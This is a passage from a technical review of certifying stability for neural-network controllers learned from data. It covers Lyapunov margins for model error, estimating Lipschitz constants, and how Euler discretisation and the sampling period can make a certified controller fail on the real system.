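The middle term is at most α, the largest error at any data point. Suppose every pair lies within δ of a data point, and let K_f and K_φ be Lipschitz constants of F and φ. The other two terms are then at most K_f δ and K_φ δ. The model error, which here is an error in the rate of change, is therefore at most

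ε = K_f δ + α + K_φ δ.

If the length of ∇V is below M, the true dV/dt exceeds the model's by at most Mε. So V falls in the real system if it falls in the model at a rate of more than β, where

K_f δ + α + K_φ δ < β/M.

Here β is the margin, not the Gaussian process multiplier of the previous section. For K_f = K_φ = 2, δ = 0.01, α = 0.005 and M = 3, the model error is 0.02 + 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.045, so β must exceed 0.135. Halving α lowers this threshold only to 0.1275, but halving δ lowers it to 0.075. Reducing δ requires more data, while longer training can reduce α.

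### Training against a solver

The network for the dynamics has one hidden layer of 100 to 200 neurons. The network for V has only six hidden neurons, which keeps the solver's formulas short. The controller has the form u = C tanh(kx + b), where C sets the actuator limits. Its weights k start from a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller. Zhou and colleagues can compute this starting point because they assume that the linearised system at the target is known.

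Training penalises states where V is negative or rising, and a non-zero V at the target. A further penalty keeps ∇V small, because a smaller M allows a smaller β. The solver, dReal, then searches for a state where V ≤ 0 or where dV/dt in the model is at least −β. If it finds one, the algorithm adds that state to the training set, retrains and recalculates β, but this loop is not guaranteed to end.

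If dReal reports no violation, none exists, but a violation it does report may be spurious because the solver works with a tolerance, set to 0.01 in the experiments. The solver may therefore reject a V that falls at a rate between β and β + 0.01.

The solver cannot verify that dV/dt is below −β at the target, where dV/dt is zero. It therefore skips a small ball around the target, and Zhou and colleagues assume that the controller stabilises the system from inside that ball.

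### Three experiments and their constants

The Van der Pol oscillator is a two-dimensional system without a control input, and its origin attracts every state inside a closed curve. The unicycle is a wheeled vehicle that follows a circle by controlling its turning rate. Its states are the errors in distance and heading. The third system is a pendulum that a motor balances upright.

| | Van der Pol | Unicycle | Pendulum |
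|---|---|---|---|
| K_f | 3.46 | 45 | 33.2 |
| K_φ | 5.20 | 108 | 634 |
| Largest distance to the data, δ | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Largest error on the data, α | 0.0085 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Bound on the gradient of V, M | 1.25 | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| M(K_f δ + α + K_φ δ) | 0.0160 | 0.0988 | 0.0196 |
| Margin used, β | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Radius of the region checked | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Radius of the excluded ball | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

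The decrease margin exceeds the error bound in all three cases, though only narrowly for the unicycle and the pendulum. Zhou and colleagues report larger certified regions than a linear-quadratic regulator gives. For the oscillator, the certified region is comparable to the one the same method finds with the true equations.

In the pendulum experiment, K_φ δ makes up 83% of the model error, because the bound on the network's slope is 19 times the bound on the system's. A less steep network would make this term much smaller. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network can approximate F as closely as desired with a Lipschitz constant barely above F's, but ordinary training didn't produce one here. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes network architectures that limit the Lipschitz constant by design, as well as sector bounds, which confine each activation function between two straight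 lines and so preserve more information about the network than one global constant does.

The values of δ require a lot of data. For the oscillator, Zhou and colleagues use nine million points on a square of side 3. On a regular grid, these points would be 0.001 apart, and every state would lie within 0.0007 of one. That is more than the stated 0.0005, but the required margin of 0.018 would still be below β. With independent random points, the largest distance from any state to its nearest point would typically be about 0.0024, and the required margin of 0.037 would be well above β.

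With a control input, the data must cover three dimensions. Covering the space of states and inputs with balls of radius δ around the data points requires at least 5 × 10¹² points for the unicycle and 4 × 10¹⁵ for the pendulum. Once the controller is fixed, only pairs with u = π(x) matter, but the pendulum would still need about 5 × 10¹⁰ points near that surface. Zhou and colleagues calculate α on a large uniform sample of states and inputs. No practical uniform sample is this dense, so the stated δ is probably too small in both experiments.

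The pendulum's certified region also fails to meet a condition of the stability theorem, which needs a sublevel set of V that contains the excluded ball and stays inside the checked region. With the printed weights, V is about 0.13 on the edge of the checked region when the pendulum is upright and moving at 4 radians per second, but about 0.20 on the edge of the excluded ball when the pendulum is at rest at 0.4 radians. Any sublevel set that contains the whole ball therefore extends beyond the checked region. The largest sublevel set that fits in the region includes a resting pendulum only up to about 9° from vertical on one side and 11° on the other. All these resting states are inside the excluded ball, where stability is assumed. The same calculation for the unicycle shows no such conflict.

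The controller is probably robust in continuous time because its motor is very strong. The pendulum has the same mass and length as the one Berkenkamp and colleagues simulated, but more than 50 times the torque. But the strong motor makes the controller sensitive to the sampling period. Near the upright position, its velocity feedback is so steep that a digital version would be unstable unless it updated more than about 1,400 times a second.

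A constant β also requires the same margin everywhere, even where the model is accurate. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) let the bound on the disturbance depend on the state. They train V and the controller as networks with limited Lipschitz constants, and verify the conditions by branch and bound, which repeatedly splits the region into smaller pieces. They test the method in simulation on six systems.

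### A constant that data cannot supply

The budget is valid only if K_f is at least the true Lipschitz constant of F. Zhou and colleagues assume that this constant is known. They could calculate it in their experiments because they had the equations that generated the data, which an engineer with an unknown system would not have. For the pendulum, 33.214 is the steepest slope of the true equation, √(19.62² + 2.67² + 26.67²), where the three numbers are the largest slopes in angle, velocity and torque.

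The obvious substitute is the largest slope between any two data points,

max ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖ / ‖z − z′‖.

This value can fall far below the true constant. Suppose the true system is dx/dt = −x + 0.2 sin(100πx) and the data points are at multiples of 0.01. The sine term is zero at every data point, so the data match dx/dt = −x exactly. The network learns φ = −x with α = 0, and the steepest slope in the data is 1. With δ = 0.005 and V = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the budget gives a margin of 0.02, and the check passes wherever |x| > 0.1.

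The true system, started at x = 1, settles at about x = 0.186. Its Lipschitz constant is 63.8, and with that value the check passes only for |x| above 0.57, where V does decrease.

More data yields the true Lipschitz constant only in the limit. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) uses the smallest constant consistent with the data and proves that this estimate converges to the true constant as the data accumulate. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that no upper bound can be estimated from a finite sample unless every point has been sampled, and constructs a lower confidence bound instead. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that, with random samples, estimating the constant gets harder as the dimension grows, whatever the function.

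Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, estimate the Lipschitz constant by extrapolating beyond the largest observed slope. They draw a batch of random pairs of points, record the steepest slope, and repeat this for many batches. They then fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to the recorded slopes, and use the upper end of a confidence interval for that limit as the Lipschitz constant. The stated probability that this overestimates the true constant is valid only as the number of pairs in each batch goes to infinity. Random points would probably reveal the sine in the example above, but would probably miss a steep feature that occupies a millionth of the region unless millions of points were drawn.

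Knuth and colleagues also reduce the budget by estimating the Lipschitz constant L of the error F − φ, instead of adding K_f and K_φ. A good model has nearly the same slopes as the system, so L can be far smaller than K_f + K_φ. The model error is at most Lδ + α. (They work with one-step maps, but the argument is the same.) In their one-dimensional illustration, L is 0.19, δ is 0.36 and α is 0.116, which gives a bound of 0.186. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) uses the same approach and points out that only estimating L needs new data from the real system. The other constants involve only the learned model, and existing methods can bound them with certainty.

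Noise complicates slope estimates because two measurements at the same point can have different outcomes, which makes the slope between them infinite. Knuth and colleagues therefore assume a deterministic system. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) instead corrects the slopes for bounded noise. With at least (1/p) ln(1/q) sample points, it guarantees with confidence 1 − q that the estimated bound fails with a probability below p for newly drawn points. For 99% confidence and a failure probability below 0.1%, this requires about 4,605 points. This guarantee is too weak for a stability proof, which needs the bound to hold everywhere, because the bound may fail where the system is steepest.

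So K_f has to come from knowledge of the system, such as the largest force an actuator can produce and the smallest possible mass. An engineer with such knowledge may be able to use it more directly.

### Known basis functions

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* assumes the engineer knows which terms can appear in the equations, but not their coefficients. In symbols, F(x, u) = A Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix. For a pendulum, the list contains the angle, the velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. It may also include terms whose coefficients turn out to be zero.

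If the measured rates of change are exact, four suitable measurements determine the pendulum's coefficients. The model is then correct at every state, including states far from the data, and the terms K_f δ and K_φ δ disappear from the budget. The experiment uses 50 measurements, whereas the Lipschitz bound would need 4 × 10¹⁵. However, no error term covers a function missing from the list, such as dry friction in the pivot. If the list for the sine example above contained only x, the method would fit the data perfectly and lead to the same mistake.

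Measurements of a rate of change are rarely exact. Let Y be the matrix of measured rates, Z₀ the matrix of basis functions at the same points, and D the unknown perturbations, so that Y = AZ₀ + D. Then A = (Y − D)Z₀⁺, where Z₀⁺ is a right inverse of Z₀. Write q = Z₀⁺Z(x, π(x)). The true rate of change of V is

dV/dt = ∇V · Yq − ∇V · Dq.

The computer can evaluate ∇V · Yq. The remaining term has magnitude at most ‖Δᵀ∇V‖ ‖q‖, where Δ is a known bound on the perturbations. The paper replaces this product with ½(a‖Δᵀ∇V‖² + ‖q‖²/a), which is at least as large for every a > 0. Training optimises a together with the two networks, and V must decrease in the model by more than this upper bound.

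In the paper's examples, q goes to zero at the target, and so does ∇V if V has a smooth minimum there. The margin therefore shrinks towards the target, unlike the constant β of Zhou and colleagues. More data does not shrink the margin, because the bound Δ grows with the square root of the number of measurements. The paper reports that this growth makes certification harder, though certification still succeeded with 1,000 measurements.

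The solver again checks the region outside a small ball, but here the paper also analyses the ball itself. Near the target, the closed loop consists of a linear part and a remainder that grows with the square of the distance from the target. If the linear part is stable, some quadratic function xᵀPx decreases along its trajectories. The same function also decreases in the full system up to a radius R, which depends on the second derivatives of the closed loop. A trajectory that enters the ball must stay within radius R, so a sublevel set of xᵀPx must contain the ball and fit within that radius. This is possible if the ball's radius is below R√(λ_min/λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P.

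The paper applies the method to the chaotic Lorenz system, an iron ball levitated by an electromagnet, and a pendulum with perturbed data. The radii below are in coordinates scaled so that each state variable runs from −1 to 1.

| | Lorenz system | Magnetic levitation | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Perturbation of each measured rate | none | none | up to 0.01 |
| Radius of the excluded ball | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
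| Largest radius the local analysis allows | 0.828 | 0.062 | 0.212 |

All three controllers pass, but the local analysis again estimates a maximum from samples. The paper uses the largest second derivative found over a dense set of sampled states, which may be smaller than the true maximum. It also samples only inside the excluded ball, although the argument uses the bound in the larger sublevel set around it. The margin for error is large for the Lorenz system and the pendulum, but for magnetic levitation, second derivatives about 55% larger than the sampled ones would invalidate the proof. This problem is easier to fix than the one in K_f, because the identified model and the controller are explicit formulas, so interval arithmetic can bound their derivatives over a whole region.

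### How far a margin at one sample reaches

If the decrease condition holds with a strict margin at a sampled state, it also holds at nearby states. In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate how far from the sample it holds. An observer estimates a system's state from incomplete measurements, and here V measures the estimation error, which should go to zero. Let G be an upper bound on dV/dt + ρV, where ρ > 0 is the desired decay rate. Where G ≤ 0, V decays at least at that rate.

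Within a distance r of a sample, G can rise by at most C₁r + C₂r². If G is negative at the sample, it stays at or below zero up to the radius

r = (−C₁ + √(C₁² + 4C₂|G|)) / (2C₂).

For example, with C₁ = 4, C₂ = 10 and G = −0.5, the radius is 0.1. Doubling the margin to G = −1 increases the radius to 0.17. This formula gives the distance between samples for a given margin, much like the adaptive grid that Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest, whereas with a uniform grid the distance is fixed first and the margin is calculated from it.

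The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on known matrices and on the observer's Lipschitz constant, which we can bound because the network is known. The unknown part of the system enters only through an assumed bound on how fast the disturbance changes. That bound plays the role of K_f, and we cannot prove it from the data either.

Wang and colleagues also prove that enough random samples, each with a sufficient margin, cover the whole region with high probability. For a unit square with a radius of at least 0.1 around each sample, their formula gives about 2,250 samples for 99% confidence, while a regular grid needs 64 points. In six dimensions, the formula gives about six billion samples. The theorem cannot apply to a region that includes zero error, because G is zero there and samples nearby cannot have the required margin.

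The final certificate does not depend on this coverage, because Wang and colleagues use the samples only to pre-train the network. They then adjust it until it satisfies a matrix inequality that proves stability. For an observer with 576 neurons, the two stages together took 895 seconds, compared with 2,210 seconds for training on the matrix inequality alone.

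## A controller that stabilises the Euler model but not the real system

Zhou and colleagues certify their controllers as if the input updated continuously, but a digital controller holds its input constant for a sampling period T. A short enough T can make this difference harmless. For example, the controller u = −2x from the first section still stabilises dx/dt = x + u for any T below about 1.1.

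Nešić, Teel and Kokotović (1999), in *Sufficient conditions for stabilization of sampled-data nonlinear systems via discrete-time approximations*, describe a controller that stabilises the Euler model but not the real system, however short the sampling period. They also prove conditions that rule out such failures, and a policy learned on an approximate model has to meet the same conditions.

### The double integrator

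Consider a cart of unit mass on a frictionless track, with position x₁ and velocity x₂. The controller applies a force u, so dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u. Control engineers call this system the double integrator. If u stays constant for a time T, the exact next state is

(x₁ + Tx₂ + ½T²u, x₂ + Tu).

The Euler model leaves out the term ½T²u, because it moves the cart at its initial velocity for the whole period. The controller is

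u = −x₁/T − 2x₂/T.

Substituting it into both versions gives

Euler model: (x₁, x₂) → (x₁ + Tx₂, −x₁ − x₂)

Real system: (x₁, x₂) → ((1 − T/2)x₁, −x₁ − x₂)

The Euler version has eigenvalues ±√(1 − T). Every two steps multiply the state by 1 − T, so the state decays to zero when T is below 1. The real system has eigenvalues 1 − T/2 and −1 for every T. Because of the eigenvalue −1, one component of the state changes sign at each step and never shrinks. Starting from position 0 and velocity 1 with T = 0.1, the two versions behave as follows.

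| Update | Euler model | Real system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 0.9) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.09, −0.9) | (0, −1) |
| 4 | (0, 0.81) | (0, 1) |

Almost every other initial state leads to the same alternation. From position 1 and velocity 0, the position decays to zero, but the velocity ends up alternating between 0.51 and −0.51. Sampling faster only makes the alternation faster. At T = 0.001, a cart that starts at (0, 1) reverses its velocity a thousand times a second.

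The Euler model has a valid Lyapunov function, V(x) = ‖x‖ + ‖f̂(x)‖/√(1 − T), where f̂(x) is the next state in the model. Because two model steps multiply the state by 1 − T, one model step multiplies V by √(1 − T). At T = 0.1, the first model step from (0, 1) reduces V from 2.06 to 1.95, but in the real system V stays at 2.06.

### Gains that grow like 1/T

The error of the Euler model is ½T²|u|. With a fixed input it would shrink with the square of T, but here the input grows like 1/T. The error is therefore

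(T/2)|x₁ + 2x₂|,

which is proportional to T. (The paper prints 2T|x₁ + x₂|, a slip that does not affect the argument.) At (0, 1), the error is T. The Euler model, meanwhile, shrinks the state by a fraction of about T/2 per step. Since the error and the decrease are both proportional to T, reducing T reduces them together and the error never becomes negligible.

Checking the decrease against the margin L_V ε from the first section would reveal this failure. At T = 0.1, V has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.74 and the error at (0, 1) is 0.1, so V would have to fall by 0.27 in the model, but it falls by only 0.11. An engineer would miss the problem by treating the Euler model as exact, or by assuming that its error is proportional to T² without looking at the controller.

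For learned policies, the Lipschitz constant L_π is the quantity to watch. In the double integrator it is √5/T, which is 22 at T = 0.1 and 224 at T = 0.01. In general, the Euler error is roughly proportional to T² times the state's speed, and a steep policy produces speeds of up to about L_π‖x‖. The error is therefore small compared with T only if T × L_π is small. If an engineer trains a policy once and runs it at shorter and shorter periods, L_π stays fixed and T × L_π goes to zero. If the engineer retrains the policy for each T, in a simulator that takes one Euler step per update, L_π may grow as T falls. Such a simulator can reward steep policies for reaching the target within a few updates, although the real system would not follow the simulated path.

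Actuator limits make this failure milder. If |u| can't exceed u_max, the Euler error is at most ½T²u_max, and the alternation between (0, a) and (0, −a) is possible only for a up to ½Tu_max. With u_max = 10 and T = 0.01, the velocity would alternate between 0.05 and −0.05 at most. The cart still doesn't come to rest, but the oscillation shrinks as T decreases. Neural policies with a bounded output layer, such as the tanh controller of Zhou and colleagues, limit the oscillation in the same way.

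Steep gains are not always harmful. Nešić and colleagues also consider dx/dt = x + u with u = −(1/T + 1)x. In the Euler model, every state reaches zero in one step. At T = 0.1, the real next state is −0.05x, so the system converges quickly. The error is again proportional to T, but here V = |x| falls to zero in the model. Whether the real system converges depends on the size of the error relative to the decrease in V.

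### One-step consistency

Nešić and colleagues call a model one-step consistent with the real system if its error over one step shrinks faster than T. In symbols, for every bounded region there must be a function ρ, which increases from ρ(0) = 0, such that

‖f(x, π(x)) − f̂(x, π(x))‖ ≤ Tρ(T)

at every state x in the region and for every sufficiently small T. The policy π may itself depend on T. The factor T is there because a shorter period means more steps. One second contains 1/T steps, so errors of size T per step could add up to something that doesn't shrink at all, whereas errors of Tρ(T) add up to about ρ(T).

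We can check this condition without knowing the exact map f. Suppose that the state never moves faster than M in or near the region, so ‖F(y, π(x))‖ ≤ M, and that the rate F has Lipschitz constant L_F in the state. At a time s after the update, the state has moved by at most Ms, so the rate has changed by at most L_F Ms. The Euler model ignores this change. Adding it up over the period gives an error of at most

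½L_F MT²,

so the Euler model is one-step consistent with ρ(T) = ½L_F MT.

This argument requires one M that works for every small T, and the double integrator has no such M. At (0, 1), the force is −2/T, so M grows like 1/T. Since L_F = 1, the bound becomes about ½ × (2/T) × T² = T, which matches the actual error.

### Why half of the decrease survives

The central step of the stability proof uses the same inequality as the margin for model error. Suppose that V decreases in the model by at least Tα(‖x‖), where α is continuous, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. With one-step consistency and a Lipschitz constant L_V,

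V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ V(f̂(x, π(x))) + L_V Tρ(T) ≤ V(x) − T[α(‖x‖) − L_V ρ(T)].

Both the decrease and the error contain a factor T, so only the bracket matters. Choose an outer radius D and a small inner radius r. Between them, α has a positive minimum m. Because ρ(T) goes to zero, L_V ρ(T) is at most m/2 once T is small enough. Then

V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ V(x) − (T/2)α(‖x‖),

so at least half of the decrease survives in the real system.

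For the system dx/dt = x + u, with u = −2x held constant over each sampling period T and V = |x|, V decreases by T|x| per step in the Euler model, and the model's one-step error is (eᵀ − 1 − T)|x|. The error is at most half of this decrease for T up to 0.76. The real system is stable for T up to about 1.1, so requiring the error to stay within half of the decrease is conservative.

The theorem has three conditions:

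- V decreases in the model by at least Tα(‖x‖), with the same α for every small T. V itself may change with T, but it must stay between two fixed functions of ‖x‖ that are zero only at the target.
- V has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow as T falls. The paper requires this only on bounded regions that exclude the target, so V may be infinitely steep at the target itself.
- The model is one-step consistent. For an Euler model, inputs that stay bounded as T falls are enough, provided F is bounded and varies continuously with the state.

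The double integrator meets the first two conditions with the V above, and fails only the third.

Inside the inner radius r, α(‖x‖) may be smaller than the error, so V can rise. It can rise only a little in one step, and outside r it falls again, so the state stays in a small neighbourhood of the target. A short enough T makes the starting region as large and this neighbourhood as small as desired. Control theorists call this semiglobal practical stability.

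A Lyapunov proof depends only on the model's error over one step, so it can work even when the model's long-run predictions are wrong. Nešić and colleagues show this with a two-variable example, in which a discontinuous controller switches off the second input in the wedge 0.1x₁ < x₂ < 10x₁. In the Euler model, a state that starts at (1, 0.1) moves straight towards zero along the edge of the wedge, with both inputs on. In the real system, x₁ shrinks slightly faster, so the state enters the wedge and x₂ stays near 0.1 for about 4.6 time units, by which time x₂ has fallen to 0.001 in the model. Even so, V = |x₁| + |x₂| falls at every step in both the model and the real system, and both converge to zero. A proof that relied on the real state following the model's trajectory would fail here.

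### Three more failures

Nešić and Teel (2004), in *A framework for stabilization of nonlinear sampled-data systems*, set separate conditions for the model and the controller. The model must be accurate for all inputs up to some bound, and the controller's inputs must stay within a bound as the sampling period T falls. An engineer can therefore check the model once and reuse it for many controllers. The double integrator's Euler model meets the first condition, but its controller fails the second. Three further examples show what happens when a controller fails the conditions.

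The first adds a third variable to the double integrator, so that the controller sets the rate at which the acceleration changes. The controller

u = −x₁/T³ − 3x₂/T² − 3x₃/T

brings the Euler model to zero in three steps. The real system has an eigenvalue of about −2.644 for every T, so the state grows 2.6-fold at each update. Sampling faster makes this worse. At T = 0.01 the state grows about 17,000-fold in a tenth of a second. Nešić and Teel call this control with excessive force. Besides the unbounded input, the model's state can briefly become very large before it returns to zero, and this overshoot has no bound that holds for all T.

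In the second example, the input stays bounded but the decrease is too small. The system is again dx/dt = x + u, and the model is (1 + T)x + (eᵀ − 1)u, which treats the input exactly and the state by Euler's method. The controller sets the model's next state to (1 − ½T²)x. The real next state is (eᵀ − T − ½T²)x, which is larger in magnitude than x for every T > 0 and nonzero x. At T = 0.1, the model state shrinks by 0.5% per step, while the real state grows by 0.017%. The model is one-step consistent, with an error of about ½T²|x|. But the model's decrease is also ½T²|x|, not proportional to T, so the error cancels it. As T goes to zero, the controller approaches u = −x, which keeps the state constant.

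The third example keeps T fixed. The system is dx/dt = u, and the model overestimates the effect of the input by a small fraction. The controller moves the model's state to the next whole number closer to zero, so the model's state goes from 2.5 to 2, then 1, then 0. The real state falls slightly short of each target. If it covers 99% of each intended move, it goes from 2.5 to 2.005, and the controller again aims for 2. The real state never gets below 2, however small the error in the model.

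The function V = |x| satisfies the plain decrease condition in this model, since every non-zero state moves closer to zero. But V barely decreases from a state just above 2, which leaves no margin for error. No continuous V decreases by a positive amount that varies continuously with the state. The framework allows discontinuous controllers if a suitable continuous V exists, so the controller's discontinuity is not a problem in itself.

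### How the sampling period limits the region of attraction

Nešić and colleagues test their theory on the system dx/dt = x³ + u. Without control, a state that starts at 5 reaches infinity after 0.02 seconds. The controller u = −x − x³ cancels the cubic term in the Euler model, so the model's next state is (1 − T)x, which converges to zero from every starting state if the sampling period T is below 2.

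They also design a controller from a second-order model, which includes the first change of the rate within the period. The rate x³ + u itself changes at the rate 3x²(x³ + u), so the model adds ½T² × 3x²(x³ + u) to the Euler step. The controller that again gives (1 − T)x is

u = −x/(1 + 1.5Tx²) − x³.

This controller pushes less hard than the Euler-based controller at large x, where the Euler model underestimates the effect of the push. The comparison also includes u = −x − 3x³, a controller from continuous-time theory whose output is held constant between updates. Simulations gave the following regions of attraction.

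| Sampling period T | Euler-based | Second-order | Continuous-time design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±19.1 | ±21 | ±8.2 |
| 0.1 | ±5.1 | ±5.8 | ±2.5 |
| 0.5 | ±1.8 | ±2.3 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±1 | ±1.5 | ±0.55 |

All three controllers satisfy the theory. As the table shows, their stability is semiglobal, meaning that any starting state is in each controller's region of attraction if T is short enough, but the region is limited at any fixed T. The second-order model enlarges the region by 9% at T = 0.01 and by 50% at T = 1, but requires a more complicated controller.

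The Euler-based region is bounded because the held input overshoots. At T = 1, the Euler model predicts that every state reaches zero in one step, but in the real system a state that starts at 1 lands at about −0.88. The input −2 is right at x = 1, where the cubic term pushes outwards, but too strong once x falls and that push weakens. A state that starts slightly further out lands further from zero than it started, and each swing is larger than the last.

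A controller with a larger region can still handle sensor error worse. In *State measurement error-to-state stability results based on approximate discrete-time models*, Vallarella and Haimovich (2018) add a sensor error to the same system. If the sensor always reads 1 too low, the Euler-based controller makes the state move at the rate 3x² − 4x + 2 after each update. This is positive for every x, so the state diverges even if it starts at the target. Under the same error and with sufficiently fast sampling, the continuous-time design keeps the state bounded, with a stable resting point at about 3.1, though this is far from the target. The Euler-based controller relies on cancelling x³ exactly, while the continuous-time design has more cubic feedback than it needs to cancel x³. Vallarella and Haimovich prove that the continuous-time design tolerates bounded sensor errors in general, including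 when the sampling period varies.

### A better model instead of faster sampling

Hardware often sets a lower limit on the sampling period T, so Nešić and Teel separate T from the integration step h, which affects only the model. They replace the single Euler step of length T with N = T/h shorter steps, holding the input constant throughout. The model then approaches the exact map as h decreases, while T stays fixed.

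For dx/dt = x + u with u = −2x, a model with N steps gives the next state as [2 − (1 + T/N)ᴺ]x. At T = 1.2 the results are:

| Model | Next state | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One Euler step | −0.20x | stable |
| Five Euler steps | −0.93x | stable |
| Ten Euler steps | −1.11x | unstable |
| Exact | −1.32x | unstable |

With the better model, the engineer can see that the controller fails at this period and that the system needs a different controller or a shorter period.

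Runge–Kutta methods improve the model more efficiently by evaluating the rate at several points within the period and combining the results. For the double integrator, a single second-order step is exact because position is quadratic in time under a constant force. Using it would have revealed the eigenvalue −1. *Sufficient Conditions for Detectability of Approximately Discretized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves a similar consistency property for Euler and second-order Runge–Kutta models in the related problem of estimating a state from measurements.

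Designing for the discrete-time model can also help if done carefully. Nešić and Teel compare two controllers for a two-variable system with a quadratic instability. One comes from continuous-time theory, and the other adds a correction proportional to T, derived from the Euler model. In simulation, the corrected controller had a region of attraction at least four times as large at every period they tested. But they point out that a similar design procedure can produce the destabilising controller for the three-variable system above.

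With T fixed, the region of attraction is usually bounded even when the model is perfect. In the cubic system, a state that starts far enough out can reach infinity before the next update, and no controller that waits for that update can prevent this.

### From practical to asymptotic stability

The theorem of 1999 allows for an error of Tρ(T) everywhere, including at the target. The Euler error is often smaller there. Vallarella, Cardone and Haimovich (2020), in *Semiglobal exponential input-to-state stability of sampled-data systems*, prove that it is at most

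L̄T²‖F(x, u)‖

for some constant L̄ that depends on the region. At the target the system is at rest, so F is zero. If the closed loop's rate of change has Lipschitz constant K, then ‖F(x, π(x))‖ ≤ K‖x‖ and the error shrinks in proportion to the distance from the target.

Suppose that V falls in the model by at least aT‖x‖ for some a > 0. In the real system it then falls by at least

T‖x‖(a − L_V L̄KT).

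The sign no longer depends on x, so a single T below a/(L_V L̄K) works arbitrarily close to the target. The state converges to the target itself, not just to a neighbourhood of it.

Vallarella and colleagues prove this without relying on V. They assume that the model's state decays exponentially, and consider a time window long enough for it to shrink to, say, 40% of its initial size. If T is short enough, the real state differs from the model's at the end of the window by at most 10% of the initial size, so it has shrunk to at most 50%. The same argument applies to each later window because the allowed difference shrinks along with the state. The proven decay is slower than the model's. If the model decays like e⁻ᵗ, their formula with these percentages gives a rate of 0.36 and allows the state to grow up to 2.2-fold at first.

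Their condition covers every explicit Runge–Kutta model that meets the basic accuracy requirement, including Euler's, as long as the policy is zero at the target and its outputs and steepness stay bounded as T falls. The Euler-based controller for the cubic system meets this condition, so for any bounded set of starting states, the real state converges exponentially to zero if T is short enough.

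*On the stability of nonlinear sampled-data systems and their continuous-time limits* (2022) compares the sampled system with a continuously updating one. Its theorem again requires a policy whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded as T falls, which excludes gains that grow like 1/T. The policy must also approach a continuous-time policy as T goes to zero, and the difference between the two policies must shrink in proportion to ‖x‖. Under these conditions, the sampled system converges to the target from any bounded set of starting states, and exponentially near the target, if and only if the continuous-time system converges from every starting state, and exponentially near the target.

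The exponential part is essential. For the system dx/dt = u, the policy u = Tx − x³ becomes −x³ as T goes to zero, and the continuous-time system then converges to zero from every start, though not exponentially. With a period T, the real next state is x + T²x − Tx³, and the state comes to rest at x = √T or x = −√T, which is 0.1 away from the target when T = 0.01. The disturbance T²x is small and vanishes at zero, but near the target the decrease of Tx³ is even smaller, so at most practical stability holds.

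These theorems partly close the gap in continuous-time certificates for neural controllers. A trained network that does not depend on the sampling period T has a fixed Lipschitz constant, so if its continuous-time loop has the required stability, some T is short enough to preserve stability under sampling. The theorems don't give a useful value for that T.

Errors near the target also matter for models learned from data. In the first section's example, the model f̂ = 0.8x had an error of up to 0.05 everywhere, so the real system could come to rest away from the target. If the error is at most 0.05|x|, the real state shrinks to at most 0.85 times its size at each step and converges to zero. *Data-driven Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses such a proportional bound to prove asymptotic stability for a controller that repeatedly optimises its next inputs with a learned model. The earlier conference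 version proved only practical stability. Because a proportional bound can be very loose far from the target, *Data-driven Model Predictive Control* and *Stability of data-driven Koopman MPC with terminal conditions* (2025) both combine it with a uniform bound.

The proportional bound requires the learned model to be exact at the target, which is reasonable if the engineer knows the target is an equilibrium and builds this into the model. *Koopman-based control of nonlinear systems with closed-loop guarantees* (2024) designs a sampled controller directly on a learned discrete-time model and obtains exponential stability of the real system, without measuring rates of change. More often the guarantee is weaker. The review *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026) notes that approximation errors and held measurements commonly lead to practical stability results, including for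 neural controllers. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) aims for practical stability and trains the controller together with a Lyapunov function.

### What happens between updates

When the double integrator starts at (0, 1) with T = 0.1, the measured position is 0 at every update, so the sampled positions match those of a cart at rest at the target. Between updates, the cart moves out to 0.025 on one side and returns, then does the same on the other side over the next interval.

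If the state moves no faster than M, it moves by at most MT within one period, so V can rise by at most L_V MT above its value at the last update. An engineer can keep the state within a physical limit at every instant by imposing a stricter limit at the updates. For example, if a vehicle's tilt changes by at most 2 radians per second and T = 0.02 seconds, the limit at the updates has to be 0.04 radians, or about 2.3°, below the true limit.

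Vallarella and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for the whole trajectory. For policies that do not depend on T, the bound at updates also holds between them, with no extra term. This is because their stability result holds for every sequence of sampling periods below some maximum, so we can treat any instant between updates as the end of a shorter period, during which the policy would have applied the same input. A policy that depends on T, such as the second-order controller for the cubic system, might have applied a different input for the shorter period, so the bound has an additional term proportional to the time since the last update.

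Both bounds apply only if the inputs stay bounded as T falls. If the gains grow like 1/T, M grows too and MT does not shrink. The cart that starts at (0, 1) changes its velocity by 2 in every period, however short.

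## How the sampling period trades against model error and grid size

Under the theorems of the previous section, a short enough sampling period T preserves stability because the model's one-step error shrinks faster than T. A learned model also has errors from imperfect training or imprecise sensors, which may not shrink with T. If they don't, the proof of stability fails when T is too short. Combining all the errors in one inequality gives a best value for T and how fine the grid has to be.

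### One inequality for both errors

Suppose an engineer trains a network f̂ on transitions from a simulator that takes one Euler step per control update. The network's prediction differs from the simulator's next state by at most ε, and the simulator's next state differs from the real one by the Euler error. The inequality below follows from bounds on these two errors, but it is not a published theorem.

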